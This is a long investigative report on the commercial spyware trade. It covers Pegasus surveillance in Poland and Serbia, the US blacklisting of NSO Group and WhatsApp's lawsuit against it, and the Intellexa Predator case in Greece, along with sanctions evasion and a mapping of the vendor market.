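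Polish services used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. The yearly number rose to 162 in 2021 and fell to nine in 2022, according to figures the prosecutor general gave parliament in 2024. The drop fits with Poland's absence from Israel's list of permitted countries in November 2021, but researchers also exposed the first Polish victims that December, which would have made any government more careful.

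The known targets included Krzysztof Brejza, who ran the opposition's election campaign in 2019; a judge; a prosecutor; a former mayor of Sopot; and Roman Giertych, a lawyer who represented Tusk. The surveillance of Giertych's calls also picked up Tusk's wife and daughter, and the justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, confirmed that the wife had been asking Giertych for legal advice, according to 24Kurier's *Pegasusem inwigilowano m.in. Radosława Sikorskiego oraz najbliższych Donalda Tuska*. Żurek also accused Święczkowski of ordering copies of 15 discs of this material. Święczkowski called both Tusk and Żurek liars and challenged them to produce a court order for surveillance of Tusk. If the family was recorded through someone else's phone, no such order would have been needed, so its absence would not refute the accusation.

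PiS says that it used Pegasus against crime and always with a court's approval (Notes From Poland, *Israeli producer had access to data harvested by Poland using Pegasus spyware*, 2026). The claim about the courts appears to be true. Early in the investigation, Tusk's own justice ministry, Ministerstwo Sprawiedliwości, told a member of parliament that every operation examined by then had a judge's prior consent. Sroka says the services obtained that consent with manipulated facts. Three people who worked for the bureau's Warsaw office now face charges of misleading a prosecutor and judges. A court can check an application only against what the applicant tells it, and the Israeli ministry is in much the same position when it reads a client's declaration.

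Interia's *Biegli prześwietlili system Pegasus* lists the seven people whom prosecutors had charged by October 2026. Besides the three from Warsaw, they included the former heads of the anti-corruption bureau, the Internal Security Agency and military counter-intelligence, who were accused of allowing the use of an unaccredited system. The seventh was a former deputy head of the bureau, accused of unlawfully passing on material from the surveillance of Giertych. In November prosecutors charged a former national police chief, who denies wrongdoing. By 1 December they had charged nine people, and 44 people had official status as victims. The accused have contested the charges. Notes From Poland's *Poland charges former security chiefs over use of Pegasus spyware* (2026) quotes Piotr Pogonowski, who led the Internal Security Agency, as saying that it always followed the law.

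Prosecutors also want to charge Zbigniew Ziobro, the justice minister who has said he initiated the purchase. *Pegasus scandal in Poland* (Monroy, 2026) reports that Ziobro fled to Hungary, where Viktor Orbán's government gave him asylum, and moved to the United States after Orbán lost power. Poland has asked for his extradition. The European Parliament's own spyware inquiry reported in 2023, but Monroy notes that it recommended no binding consequences for governments that had misused the tools. Accountability in Poland came through the 2023 election, when voters replaced PiS.

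### Could NSO see what Poland collected?

NSO has long maintained that its clients alone operate Pegasus and that its employees cannot see what the clients collect. But the ABW's experts found that in Poland NSO alone controlled the server that infected phones, and that the anti-corruption bureau did not have the passwords to some administrator accounts, as Smalley reported in *Spyware manufacturer had access to data harvested by former Polish government* (2026). Data left Poland through a chain of foreign servers that NSO ran to disguise the data's destination. NSO's staff maintained the system remotely without interrupting the surveillance, and during that work they had full access to the system and could change its software.

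The experts concluded that NSO had the technical means to reach the collected material, but they could not establish that it had ever done so. Smalley's article opens by saying that investigators had found evidence of NSO sending data to Israel, which goes further than the prosecutors, who referred to foreign servers without placing them in Israel. The remote maintenance is a more serious finding than the foreign servers, because the data was encrypted and a server that only passes encrypted data along cannot necessarily read it.

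On 2 December 2026 Tusk wrote that Pegasus's owner "had full access" to the information that the PiS government's services had collected. Monroy points out that Tusk offered no evidence, although he may have been drawing on a closed session of parliament the day before. Żurek confirmed that NSO had the technical means to access the information but did not say whether it had done so. Tusk has also said that NSO's cooperation with Israeli intelligence is beyond doubt, without publishing proof. His family were among the victims and his main opponents are among the accused, so he has reasons to make the affair sound as bad as possible.

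*Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* (Starks, 2026) reports that NSO did not respond to questions about Tusk's claim. Its last detailed denial came in 2024, when WhatsApp argued in its lawsuit that NSO operated the spyware itself. A spokesman then repeated that only clients run the system and said WhatsApp's claims would fail in court. But Amnesty International told Starks that NSO's own internal documents show the company running the servers that deliver the spyware and relay the data, and monitoring its clients' systems.

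The Polish experts and Amnesty reached similar conclusions from different material, which makes it hard to believe NSO's claim that the system gives it no access. A technician with full access to a server can usually read what is on it. But nobody has shown that an NSO employee read any Polish file, and a company can forbid its staff to use access it has. Amnesty complains that clients have to take the company's word for this because no independent auditor checks. Amnesty has documented this kind of remote access at Intellexa, a rival vendor.

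Israel's 2007 export control law lets officials demand information and documents from registered exporters. If NSO could see what Poland was collecting, Israeli officials could in principle have demanded it, and Poland's services had no way to find out whether they did.

### NSO's controls and what outsiders can check

NSO says that it sells only to governments it has vetted, for use against terrorism and serious crime, and that its software has saved many lives. By its own account, it rates each country using public measures of corruption and the rule of law, and an internal committee reviews the proposed sale before the ministry does. Clients promise in their contracts to respect human rights. If someone complains, NSO can demand the system's logs and suspend a client that refuses.

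Bergman and Mazzetti, who were critical of the company, reported that European investigators had used Pegasus to stop terrorist plots and break up a child-abuse ring. In Poland, 578 people were put under surveillance and 44 have victim status, though some of the 44 may never have had their own phones targeted. Prosecutors have not cleared the remaining cases, but nobody has shown that most of them were political. Police forces seldom explain how they caught someone, so successes are much less likely than abuses to become public.

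The London custody case is the best evidence that NSO acts on complaints. In August 2020 a senior NSO manager called Cherie Blair, a lawyer advising the company, to say that a client might have misused Pegasus against Princess Haya and one of her lawyers. NSO later told the court that it had ended the client's contract. A researcher at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware, discovered the hacking independently around the same time, so the court did not have to rely on NSO's account. NSO was evidently able to find out whom its client had hacked, at least when it looked.

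NSO's defence in lawsuits relies on not knowing whom its clients target, but its account of its safeguards relies on knowing. If it cannot see the targets, it depends on client logs and victims' complaints to detect misuse, and most victims never learn they were hacked. If it can see them, it could have noticed that Poland was listening to the head of an opposition campaign.

Vetting by country would not have helped much in Poland either. In 2017 Poland belonged to the European Union and NATO, and its independent courts approved the surveillance. Spain, where spyware targets have included opposition politicians, stayed on the 2021 list. Scores for corruption and the rule of law rate a country overall, and a government with respectable scores can still spy on its opponents.

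NSO began publishing transparency reports in June 2021. In the first, it said it had about 60 clients in 40 countries and had cut off five clients since 2016, losing more than $100 million in revenue. NSO says confidentiality prevents it from naming clients, so outsiders could not check whether those five were the worst offenders or whether any had later returned, as Saudi Arabia reportedly did. Later reports gave similar totals. The report published in January 2026 was less useful than the first because it left out how many clients NSO had rejected, investigated or cut off, according to TechCrunch. Outsiders have been able to verify information about particular clients only through courts, parliaments, leaks or forensic work on victims' phones.

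### Serbia in 2026

Serbian students have led protests against corruption since November 2024, when a station canopy collapsed in Novi Sad and killed 16 people. In September 2026 the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, reported that it had found 14 people targeted with spyware, including a member of parliament. Starks (2026) reports in *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* that someone infected a student activist's phone with Pegasus through a zero-click attack between December 2025 and January 2026. The surveillance took place in the run-up to local elections in March.

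In October, Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) also found with high confidence that Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of the students, had been hacked with Pegasus in 2026. Apple had sent a spyware warning to Rade Bajić, a prosecutor who had investigated official corruption. Such a warning is strong evidence that a phone was targeted, but it doesn't identify the spyware used.

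The researchers have not established who operated Pegasus in these cases. The Serbian authorities are the obvious suspects, and the SHARE Foundation and Amnesty blame them for a separate program, NoviSpy, which seems to be installed on phones while the police are holding the owner. The evidence that they also operated Pegasus is only circumstantial, because a foreign government could have carried out the attack remotely. Serbia was not on the list of 37 countries that Orbach published. If Serbia was the client, either Israel has since approved it or NSO has a client that Israel's policy was supposed to exclude. If another state was responsible, an approved client used Pegasus on people who have nothing to do with terrorism or serious crime, which the December 2021 declaration forbids.

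NSO told reporters nothing specific about the students, but says in general that it stops any abuse it discovers. Apple has since fixed the flaw used to attack the activist's phone. The update protects anyone who has installed it until NSO finds another way in.

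## The US blacklisting of NSO and the WhatsApp lawsuit

Like Israel, the US government both wanted Pegasus and worried about it. The FBI paid NSO Group for a licence, and two years later the US Commerce Department blacklisted the company. The White House opposed NSO's sale to an American defence contractor in 2022, but American investors bought the company in 2025. Over the same years, WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, sued NSO in California and won.

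### The FBI as a customer

In February 2022 the FBI confirmed that it had bought a limited Pegasus licence "for product testing and evaluation only" and had never used the software in an investigation, according to SecurityWeek's *FBI Confirms It Bought Spyware From Israel's NSO Group*. The New York Times had just reported that the licence cost $5 million for one year and that the FBI tested Pegasus in 2019. A source told The Guardian that the bureau had paid another $4 million to renew. A later Times article, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted as *FBI told Israel it wanted Pegasus hacking tool for investigations*, put the FBI's total payments at about $5 million, which does not fit well with the two earlier figures.

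NSO says it programmed Pegasus not to attack phones with American numbers, so it showed officials in Washington a second product, Phantom, that could attack them. Israel had licensed Phantom for sale only to US government agencies, according to a Times report quoted by Gizmodo. The CIA, the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Secret Service and the military's Africa Command were also interested in NSO's products.

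The FBI's account of its motives was incomplete. Its director, Christopher Wray, told Congress that the bureau had wanted to learn how "bad guys" could use such tools, but the FBI had told Israel that it wanted Pegasus for investigations. It had also drafted guidelines for federal prosecutors on disclosing the use of Pegasus in criminal cases, according to internal documents described in *FBI Explored Using Spyware "Pegasus" for Criminal Investigations* (2022) by EPIC, a US privacy group. Engadget's *FBI reportedly considered using Pegasus spyware in criminal investigations* adds that officials were in the "advanced" stages of preparing to brief the bureau's leaders in late 2020 and early 2021. None of this proves that the FBI ever hacked anyone with Pegasus, and the bureau's 2022 statement did mention exploring "a potential legal use". In the summer of 2021 the FBI and the Justice Department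 decided against using NSO's hacking tools in operations.

### What the blacklisting forbids

The Commerce Department put NSO on the Entity List on 4 November 2021, along with a second Israeli spyware firm, Candiru, and two companies in Russia and Singapore that it accused of trafficking in hacking tools. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2021), investigative information showed that NSO had supplied spyware to foreign governments, which used it to "maliciously target" officials, journalists, businesspeople, activists, academics and embassy workers. In its press release, *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021), the department also said such tools helped authoritarian governments silence dissidents abroad.

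The government needed only "reasonable cause to believe" that NSO's activities were contrary to American security or foreign policy. It gave its reason for the blacklisting but named no client and published no evidence. People close to NSO have complained that officials never explained the decision, which is only partly true.

The listing requires a licence to supply NSO with any item under the Export Administration Regulations, with a presumption that Commerce will refuse. This includes ordinary goods that normally need no licence, according to Mondaq's *Biden Administration Focus on Cybercrime Continues*. An American company would therefore need a licence to sell NSO a laptop or a server. The rule also covers foreign sellers who pass on American goods.

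The listing restricts exports to NSO. It does not freeze NSO's assets, as the Treasury's sanctions did with Wagner's, or stop anyone from investing in the company or buying from it, and NSO can still sell to foreign governments. In the month of the listing, an FBI contractor called Riva Networks completed a deal for Landmark, an NSO tool that tracks people through their phones. NCJA's *FBI says it used controversial spying tool unwittingly* recounts that the White House learned of the contract from the Times and told the FBI to find out who had been using the tool, and that the FBI found it had been using the tool itself.

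Listing a company from an allied country is unusual, and Lawfare reported that the US had warned the Israeli government beforehand. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides which companies to list. It can add a company by majority vote, but removing one requires a unanimous vote.

### What it cost NSO

NSO's chief executive, Yaron Shohat, testified in 2025 that the company had lost $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024. A Washington Post report in Stars and Stripes (2025) linked NSO's financial troubles to the US blacklisting, which cut off American technology and deterred other businesses.

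It is harder to say how much of the loss came from the listing. A consortium of journalists had exposed abuses of Pegasus in July 2021, and Israel reportedly shortened its list of permitted buyers in the same month as the American decision. NSO could have lost customers because of either event. NSO tried hard to get off the US list, which is the best evidence that the listing hurt the company.

### The attempts to sell the company and clear its name

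In 2022 the American defence contractor L3Harris held exploratory talks about acquiring NSO's technology. The Biden administration warned of "serious" counterintelligence and security risks, and the talks failed. American officials feared that Israel could learn through NSO what US agencies were doing with the software. The later finding in Poland that NSO staff could enter a client's system remotely makes this fear reasonable.

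NSO spent at least $7.6 million on lobbying between 2020 and 2024, according to *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026). It has reportedly hired more than fifteen lobbying, law and public relations firms since 2018. During the Biden administration, it tried to get its blacklisting raised in a meeting between the president and Israel's prime minister. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, NSO's lawyers asked for an urgent meeting with the secretary of state, arguing that the war showed the need for its technology.

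President Trump's return to office did not immediately help NSO. In May 2025 the National Security Council cancelled a meeting with the company after learning the evening before that it wanted to discuss the blacklist. US officials told the Post that the White House had no plans to seek NSO's removal from the list or to rescind a 2023 executive order restricting the government's use of commercial spyware. NSO had hoped to present Pegasus as a tool for border security and for fighting drug cartels.

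That autumn, investors led by the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds took control of NSO for an undisclosed price, according to Jacobs, in *Pegasus creator NSO Group reboots under new ownership, eyes US market*. In November NSO named David Friedman, Trump's former bankruptcy lawyer and ambassador to Israel, as executive chairman. Kahana (2025), in *Ex-US ambassador targets Biden blacklist in first day as NSO president*, reports that Friedman called the listing political and promised to work for its removal. He has said that NSO is now much more careful about its customers, and that he expects the administration to consider anything that might keep Americans safer.

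NSO's Entity List entry seems likely to matter even under American ownership. Panagiotopoulos thinks such ownership could make the listing redundant because the list covers only foreign companies, but the entry names NSO Group at an Israeli address, and a change of shareholders does not alter it. A new American company could buy American technology freely, but it would still need a licence to send that technology to NSO's engineers in Israel. The new owners could avoid the licence requirement only by moving much of the work to the United States or by persuading the committee.

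They may have little trouble persuading the committee if the president wants them to succeed. The regulations require NSO to show that the conduct behind the listing has stopped and that it no longer poses a significant risk. But Matthew Borman, the official who signed the 2021 rule, told the Post that all four departments would presumably agree if the administration wanted to accommodate Israel. In May 2026 a Democratic member of Congress demanded a briefing on the government's contacts with Friedman (Office of Rep. Summer Lee, *Rep. Summer Lee Demands Answers from Dept. of Commerce*, 2026). NSO was still on the list in June.

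### WhatsApp sues

WhatsApp sued in October 2019, alleging that NSO had used WhatsApp's servers to deliver Pegasus to more than 1,400 people in 20 countries, according to Access Now, a digital rights group. Courthouse News reported that, according to the complaint, NSO's system placed WhatsApp calls that could infect a phone even if nobody answered.

NSO's first defence was sovereign immunity, the rule that a state generally cannot be sued in another state's courts. NSO said that it had acted as an agent of foreign governments, whereas Blackwater and CACI, as American contractors, could try to rely on the legal protections of their own. Judge Phyllis Hamilton rejected NSO's defence in July 2020 because it was a private company, even if it acted for states. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed in November 2021, a few days after the blacklisting. It held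 that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act determines which bodies share a state's immunity, and that a private company with government clients does not qualify.

NSO asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The US government advised against it, noting that no foreign state had supported NSO's claim to share its clients' immunity and that NSO had not said which states it worked for. The Court declined to hear the case in January 2023. NSO's promise of confidentiality to its clients had thus weakened its immunity claim, and any client that came forward to support it would have had to admit to the hacking.

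### Who operated Pegasus

Hamilton ruled in late 2024 that NSO was liable under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, its Californian counterpart and WhatsApp's terms of service. According to EPIC's *NSO Group Liable Under CFAA for Hacking WhatsApp Servers*, she found that NSO had exceeded its permitted access by using WhatsApp's servers to send its infiltration code and collect information about target phones. Anyone with an account may send messages through those servers, but not code that takes over the recipient's phone. She also partly granted WhatsApp's request for sanctions because NSO had failed to hand over evidence properly, offering its source code only for inspection in Israel by an Israeli citizen.

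The lawsuit also undermined NSO's claim that its clients alone run the spyware. In the order quoted in *WhatsApp disrupted spear phishing attempts, asks court to hold NSO in contempt*, Hamilton wrote that the evidence showed NSO had taken WhatsApp's code apart and built a modified version of the app, which it used to install Pegasus through WhatsApp's servers. She also concluded that NSO had repeatedly redesigned the spyware to get past WhatsApp's security fixes. Court filings unsealed in 2024 described the client's part in an installation as entering a phone number and pressing a button.

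Panagiotopoulos reads the released documents as suggesting that NSO, not its customers, operated Pegasus. That is true of the installation, but the customers chose the targets and received the data. Even so, NSO did more than deliver a product, because each infection depended on equipment and code that it maintained.

NSO's part in installing the spyware was enough for WhatsApp to win. WhatsApp did not have to identify the governments behind the attacks or prove that any particular surveillance was unjustified, because NSO itself had misused WhatsApp's servers. Victims who sue have a harder time. In October 2026 a federal judge dismissed claims by Salvadoran journalists whose iPhones had been hacked, finding that they had not adequately alleged wrongful conduct by NSO in California (Lyskawa, 2026, *Judge Axes Salvadoran Journalists' NSO Spying Suit*).

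### From $168 million to $4 million

On 6 May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages, according to PPC Land's *WhatsApp takes NSO Group back to court for violating its spyware ban*. The punitive damages were about 376 times the compensation. The Supreme Court has said that the Constitution seldom permits a ratio above nine to one, and on 17 October Judge Hamilton cut the punitive damages to that ratio. The final judgment, including compensation, was $4,447,190.

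Courts can allow a higher ratio if the conduct was "particularly egregious", but Hamilton said there had not yet been enough cases of unlawful surveillance in the smartphone era for her to conclude that it was (Dawn, *Israeli firm barred from installing spyware on WhatsApp*, 2025). Her reasoning favours the first company to be caught, since courts have no earlier cases to compare with a new kind of wrong. It also reduced the judgment to less than the FBI had reportedly paid NSO.

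On the same day, Hamilton permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp and its users. She found that NSO's conduct caused "irreparable harm" that money could not repair, and that nobody disputed the conduct was continuing (Al Jazeera, *US court bars Israeli spyware firm from targeting WhatsApp users*, 2025). NSO had warned her that such an order could "force NSO out of business" (Smalley, *NSO seeks to overturn WhatsApp case*, 2025). It appealed in November, and in December Hamilton refused to suspend the order during the appeal, saying that NSO had not made a strong showing that it would win on liability (MLex, *NSO loses bid to stay US injunction against installing Pegaus spyware*, 2025).

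The appeal covers liability, damages and the injunction, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). The institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, filed a brief against commercial spyware in May 2026. Access Now and ten other groups filed a separate brief the same day, asking the court to keep the injunction. The Ninth Circuit had not announced a decision by the time the injunction faced its first test that October.

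### The contempt motion

In June 2026 Meta asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt of court. Meta said it had disrupted attempts to trick people into clicking links to malicious websites outside WhatsApp, and had removed test accounts and groups that NSO created. Hamilton refused on 16 October.

A finding of contempt requires "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than WhatsApp had to meet to win its case. WhatsApp relied entirely on a declaration by Andrew Blaich, an investigator at Meta, who said he had found 23 new accounts with signs of NSO testing, including registration patterns and connections to servers that NSO was known to control. WhatsApp withheld how he had found them to avoid helping spyware firms evade detection. Judge Hamilton wrote that the company had taken "a calculated risk" in limiting its evidence (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware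 maker in contempt*). Dreid (2026) reports that she also denied the motion because the order restricted NSO from making new accounts but did not specifically ban it from using existing ones.

Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at Access Now, objected that publishing detection methods would help NSO, foreign intelligence services and criminals, and that requiring it would lead to "complete impunity" for the industry. Apple had dropped its own lawsuit against NSO in September 2024 over a similar concern. The objection is a good one, though courts can protect some sensitive evidence by restricting it to lawyers and independent experts. Hamilton did not clear NSO of the allegations. WhatsApp can ask for a more precise order or return with more evidence, but each attempt would reveal to NSO something about how Meta detects its activity.

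### Whether the listing or the lawsuit did more

The listing probably did more damage to NSO's business than the lawsuit did. It took effect at once, covered every American supplier and marked the company as a risk to potential business partners. WhatsApp took almost six years to win an award smaller than NSO's lobbying bill. NSO's warning that the injunction could close it down is somewhat less credible because the company was trying to avoid the order and was still in business a year later.

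The lawsuit established more about what NSO does than the blacklisting did. The Commerce Department published a one-sentence accusation, while the lawsuit produced testimony from NSO's chief executive and findings about how the spyware reached people's phones. The injunction is also harder to lobby against, because a friendly administration could take NSO off the Entity List but cannot lift a court order that a private company has won. Meta cites NSO's conduct as a reason to keep the listing, so the two measures support each other to some extent.

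Neither measure could have ended NSO's business, because neither affects the governments that buy Pegasus or Israel's power to license the sales. Friedman and his investors now hope to add American police forces and intelligence agencies to those customers, and NSO has argued in court that a US agency's use of Pegasus is foreseeable. The injunction protects only WhatsApp, and Shohat confirmed in court that NSO also looks for other ways into phones. Within about three months of the order, someone had used Pegasus to infect the Serbian student activist's phone through a flaw in Apple's software.

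## Intellexa and the international market for intrusion tools

NSO Group has one home state, which licenses its sales. Intellexa, the group behind the Predator spyware, had companies in at least six jurisdictions, and no single government was responsible for supervising it. The United States has blacklisted and sanctioned parts of the group, and a Greek court has convicted its founder. Yet someone was still using Predator against a human rights lawyer in Pakistan in the summer of 2025.

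### A vendor without a clear home state

Tal Dilian, a former commander of an elite Israeli intelligence unit, formed Intellexa in 2018 from businesses with complementary products. *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them* (Roberts, Herr and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, traces these businesses. Cytrox, founded in North Macedonia in 2017, developed the Predator spyware. WiSpear intercepted Wi-Fi signals at long range, and Senpai analysed data from infected phones. In 2019 Intellexa formed an alliance with Nexa, a group of companies that sold interception equipment.

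That year Dilian also showed a journalist a van in Cyprus equipped to hack nearby phones. The Cypriot authorities opened an investigation, and in 2020 the group acquired a Greek company, Intellexa S.A. The publicity in Cyprus probably encouraged the move, though the group may also have had potential customers in Greece. Cyprus had closed its investigation by September 2026, according to Dnews' *Intellexa Founder Expected to Detail Greek Intelligence Role in Predator Spyware Case*.

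A sale of Predator from Greece or Ireland was not an export from Israel, so Israel had much less control over it than over a sale of Pegasus. Neither the founder's nationality nor the location of the engineers determined which state would issue the licence.

Intellexa's Predator spyware can read encrypted chats, switch on the microphone and copy stored passwords. It relies almost entirely on one-click attacks, in which the target must open a malicious link. A suspicious target may pass the link to an investigator, so Intellexa developed ways to open it without the target's help. Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025), an analysis of leaked company files, describes two systems that need the cooperation of a phone company or internet provider. A third, called Aladdin, lets the customer aim an advertisement at the target's internet address, and the phone is infected when the target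 views it. Governments can usually get those addresses from phone companies on their own territory.

### The Greek wiretapping scandal

In 2022 the financial journalist Thanasis Koukakis and Nikos Androulakis, leader of the opposition party PASOK, discovered that someone had targeted their phones with Predator. The head of the Greek intelligence service, EYP, and the prime minister's chief of staff lost their jobs. The government admitted that EYP had tapped Androulakis's calls by conventional means but denied that any state body had used Predator.

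In July 2024 Supreme Court prosecutors cleared EYP and political officials of wrongdoing. Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis has since said that the courts have judged the question of state involvement. Dnews' *Mitsotakis Sidesteps Predator Spyware Question* points out that a prosecutor's finding is not a final judgment.

On 26 February 2026 an Athens court convicted four people of unlawfully accessing information systems, violating the privacy of communications and interfering with personal data systems, according to Human Rights Watch's *Greek Court Finds Spyware Executives Guilty* (2026). Amnesty International's *Greece* (2026) identifies them as Dilian, his business partner Sara Hamou, the former Intellexa shareholder Felix Bitzios, and Yiannis Lavranos, who owned the company that allegedly obtained Predator. Each received a sentence of 126 years and eight months but would serve at most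 eight years. The court suspended the sentences pending an appeal, which was due to begin on 11 December 2026.

If the convictions stand, they will show that people who sell spyware can be criminally responsible for its use. That goes further than WhatsApp's civil case against NSO. But the trial did not establish who chose the targets. Dilian says he sold only to state agencies and had no part in what they did with Predator. In September 2026 a journalist asked Mitsotakis whether he could rule out a purchase by any Greek authority, and he declined to answer. If Dilian is truthful about his Greek sales, a state agency had Predator. If the government is right, private individuals hacked politicians, journalists and other public figures for reasons nobody has explained. Courthouse News Service's *Athens court convicts four over Greece spyware saga* (2026) gives the number of victims as more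 than 90.

Zacharias Kesses, a lawyer for some of the victims, gave the most specific evidence of a connection with the state in the Dnews interview *Ζαχαρίας Κεσσές «NB Daily»: «Μην κάνεις μήνυση και εδώ είμαστε»*. He says that EYP was watching 29 of Predator's targets during the same period, which would be hard to explain as coincidence. He also says that two senior Intellexa employees edited a 2022 cooperation agreement between EYP and North Macedonia's intelligence service, and left traces in the file. That would show that EYP worked closely with Intellexa, but not that it used Predator. Kesses represents one side, and the appeal court may see the evidence differently.

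Greece has so far convicted the sellers of the spyware and cleared the officials, while the people Polish prosecutors are known to have charged are former officials. A serving EYP officer whose phone was among the targets filed a complaint alleging espionage, but a Supreme Court prosecutor rejected it, finding too little evidence that anyone had compromised state secrets, according to Dnews' *Greek Supreme Court Decision Complicates Predator Defendants’ Position Ahead of Appeal*. In July 2026 eight victims sued Intellexa S.A. and people they linked to it for €1 million each, as The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026) reports.

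### What the American measures changed

In July 2023 the US Commerce Department put four Intellexa companies on the Entity List, accusing them of trafficking in cyber exploits. As with NSO, American firms then needed a licence to supply them. The leaked files show that Intellexa still used Microsoft Teams for internal communications in 2024, so the listing did not cut it off from American services. Export rules are harder to apply to online subscriptions than to equipment.

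In March 2024 the Treasury went further and sanctioned Dilian, Hamou and five companies. This froze any assets they had in the United States and barred Americans from doing business with them. Foreign banks usually comply too, because they need access to dollars. The table shows which companies each measure covered, as recorded by Roberts and colleagues in September 2024.

| Company | Jurisdiction | Entity List, 2023 | Treasury sanctions, March 2024 |
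|---|---|---|---|
| Intellexa S.A. | Greece | Yes | Yes |
| Intellexa Limited | Ireland | Yes | Yes |
| Cytrox AD | North Macedonia | Yes | Yes |
| Cytrox Holdings | Hungary | Yes | Yes |
| Thalestris Limited | Ireland | No | Yes |
| Four affiliates, including Senpai and the renamed WiSpear | Israel | No | No |
| Another Intellexa Limited | British Virgin Islands | No | No |

The Treasury sanctioned more people in September 2024, including Merom Harpaz and Andrea Gambazzi. The State Department also applied visa bans to 13 unnamed people who had worked in the spyware business or were close relatives of those who had. An advantage of visa bans is that they still apply when a person moves to another company.

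The sanctions disrupted Predator but did not stop it. Recorded Future, a company that tracks hackers' servers, saw Predator's infrastructure shrink after the early 2024 sanctions and then reappear within months. In December 2025 it identified two more companies, apparently advertising businesses, that may be connected to Aladdin, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Predator Spyware Maker Intellexa Evades Sanctions, New Victims Identified*. That month, Google warned several hundred account holders in countries including Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Angola and Egypt that they were likely Predator targets.

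*Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa*, in The Record, reports that the Treasury took Hamou, Harpaz and Gambazzi off its sanctions list late that same month. The Treasury said that each had shown "measures to separate themselves from the Intellexa Consortium", according to the Reuters journalist Raphael Satter. Dilian remains on the list. The Greek court convicted Hamou two months later, but over events in 2020 and 2021, so the conviction does not contradict the Treasury's finding that she had since left.

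Lifting sanctions on people who leave a company gives others a reason to leave. However, the US government had accused Hamou of providing managerial services to Intellexa, and Gambazzi's company of holding the distribution rights to Predator. In a group that could move such rights between companies, people could easily leave in name only.

### What Intellexa's staff could see

Amnesty's strongest evidence is a training video for Intellexa's support staff, recorded in mid-2023. The instructor uses TeamViewer, an ordinary remote-access program, to connect to a customer's Predator system. When a colleague asks whether it is a test system, the instructor says it is a live customer environment. The control panel lists at least ten apparent customers under code names such as Falcon and Rhino. The video contains no sign that the customer had approved the connection.

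An employee then browses the system's logs for half an hour. The logs include a failed attempt to infect a phone in Kazakhstan, with the phone's internet address, its software versions and the malicious link. The remote computer also has a login page open for the dashboard where customers choose targets and read what Predator has collected, with the username already filled in.

Amnesty International concludes that Intellexa's staff could open the customer's dashboard, but the video, as Amnesty describes it, shows only that they could reach the login page from a computer on which someone had logged in before. It also proves that they were inside the customer's private network, where the system stored the stolen messages and photographs. Amnesty accepts that a vendor needs some remote access for repairs, and cautions that the video doesn't show that Intellexa had such access to every customer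 or at all times.

Dilian's lawyer answered that he had not "operated any cyber system in Greece or anywhere else", which does not address what his support staff could access. The Polish experts who examined Pegasus found a similar arrangement for maintenance. Two rival vendors therefore had access that governments might not expect, and at least one of them, NSO, had denied having it.

### Moving, renaming and reselling

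Vendors relocate when one state tightens its controls, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026), which draws the same lesson for controls on AI models. Its example is QuaDream, an Israeli vendor that set up a subsidiary abroad to reach European customers after export controls restricted it. Sandline and Executive Outcomes used foreign companies in much the same way in the 1990s.

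Spyware vendors more often add a company in a convenient country than move their engineers there. The Atlantic Council found vendors concentrated in Israel, India and Italy in 2023, and the pattern held in 2024. Adding a company still defeats a licensing system, because the new company can sign the contract. But the home states keep more influence than they would if the vendors relocated, since most of the people with the skills still live there.

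A company can also survive the loss of a licence. Italy revoked the general export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan spyware vendor, in 2016. The company kept operating, and after a Swiss-based investor bought it, it became Memento Labs in 2019. Candiru, which the United States blacklisted alongside NSO, changed its legal name four times in nine years. The parent of Appin, an Indian company accused of hacking for hire, became Mobile Online Order Management, then Chemieast Engineering and then Sunkissed Organic Farms. Among the entities that Roberts and colleagues tracked, a name lasted 4.5 years on average, about half the life of the average vendor.

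Intermediaries make the trade harder still to follow. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026) distinguishes brokers, who typically buy and sell single flaws or exploits, from resellers, who package a vendor's finished product with training and support. A chain of brokers may separate the person who found a flaw from the government that uses it. In Mexico, ten intermediaries sold Pegasus or helped to sell it to government buyers, apparently under misleading contracts that hid both the product and NSO's name. Researchers learned of them largely through leaks and documents that a later government published. A licensing official who checks only the vendor and the final customer would miss these intermediaries.

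### Counting the market

The Atlantic Council's Mythical Beasts project is the most complete public map of the spyware trade. Its first edition covered 1992 to 2023 and listed 435 entities in 42 countries: 49 vendors, 36 subsidiaries, 24 partner firms, 20 suppliers, 32 holding companies, 95 investors and 179 individuals. *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025) extended the coverage through 2024 and reached 561 entities in 46 countries. Only four of the 130 additions were vendors, and most were investors and individuals, so the growth in the total is a poor measure of the number of firms making spyware.

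The researchers included a vendor if it advertised spyware, if journalists or civil society groups had described it as selling spyware, or if leaks or court records showed that it did. They then searched company registers for its owners, investors and staff. Registers in Britain and Czechia show a company's full history, but those in Israel, India and the United Arab Emirates show little, so the map is least complete there. The researchers also assumed that a company was still active in 2024 unless they found evidence that it had closed, so the map probably includes some closed companies.

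The Record's *US investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024* reports that the number of American investors rose from 11 to 31 in a year, putting the United States ahead of Israel with 26 and Italy with 12. These figures count investors, so a small stake counts as much as a takeover. The Entity List does not forbid investment in the firms on it, and in early 2025 the American firm Integrity Partners invested in Candiru, which had been listed since 2021.

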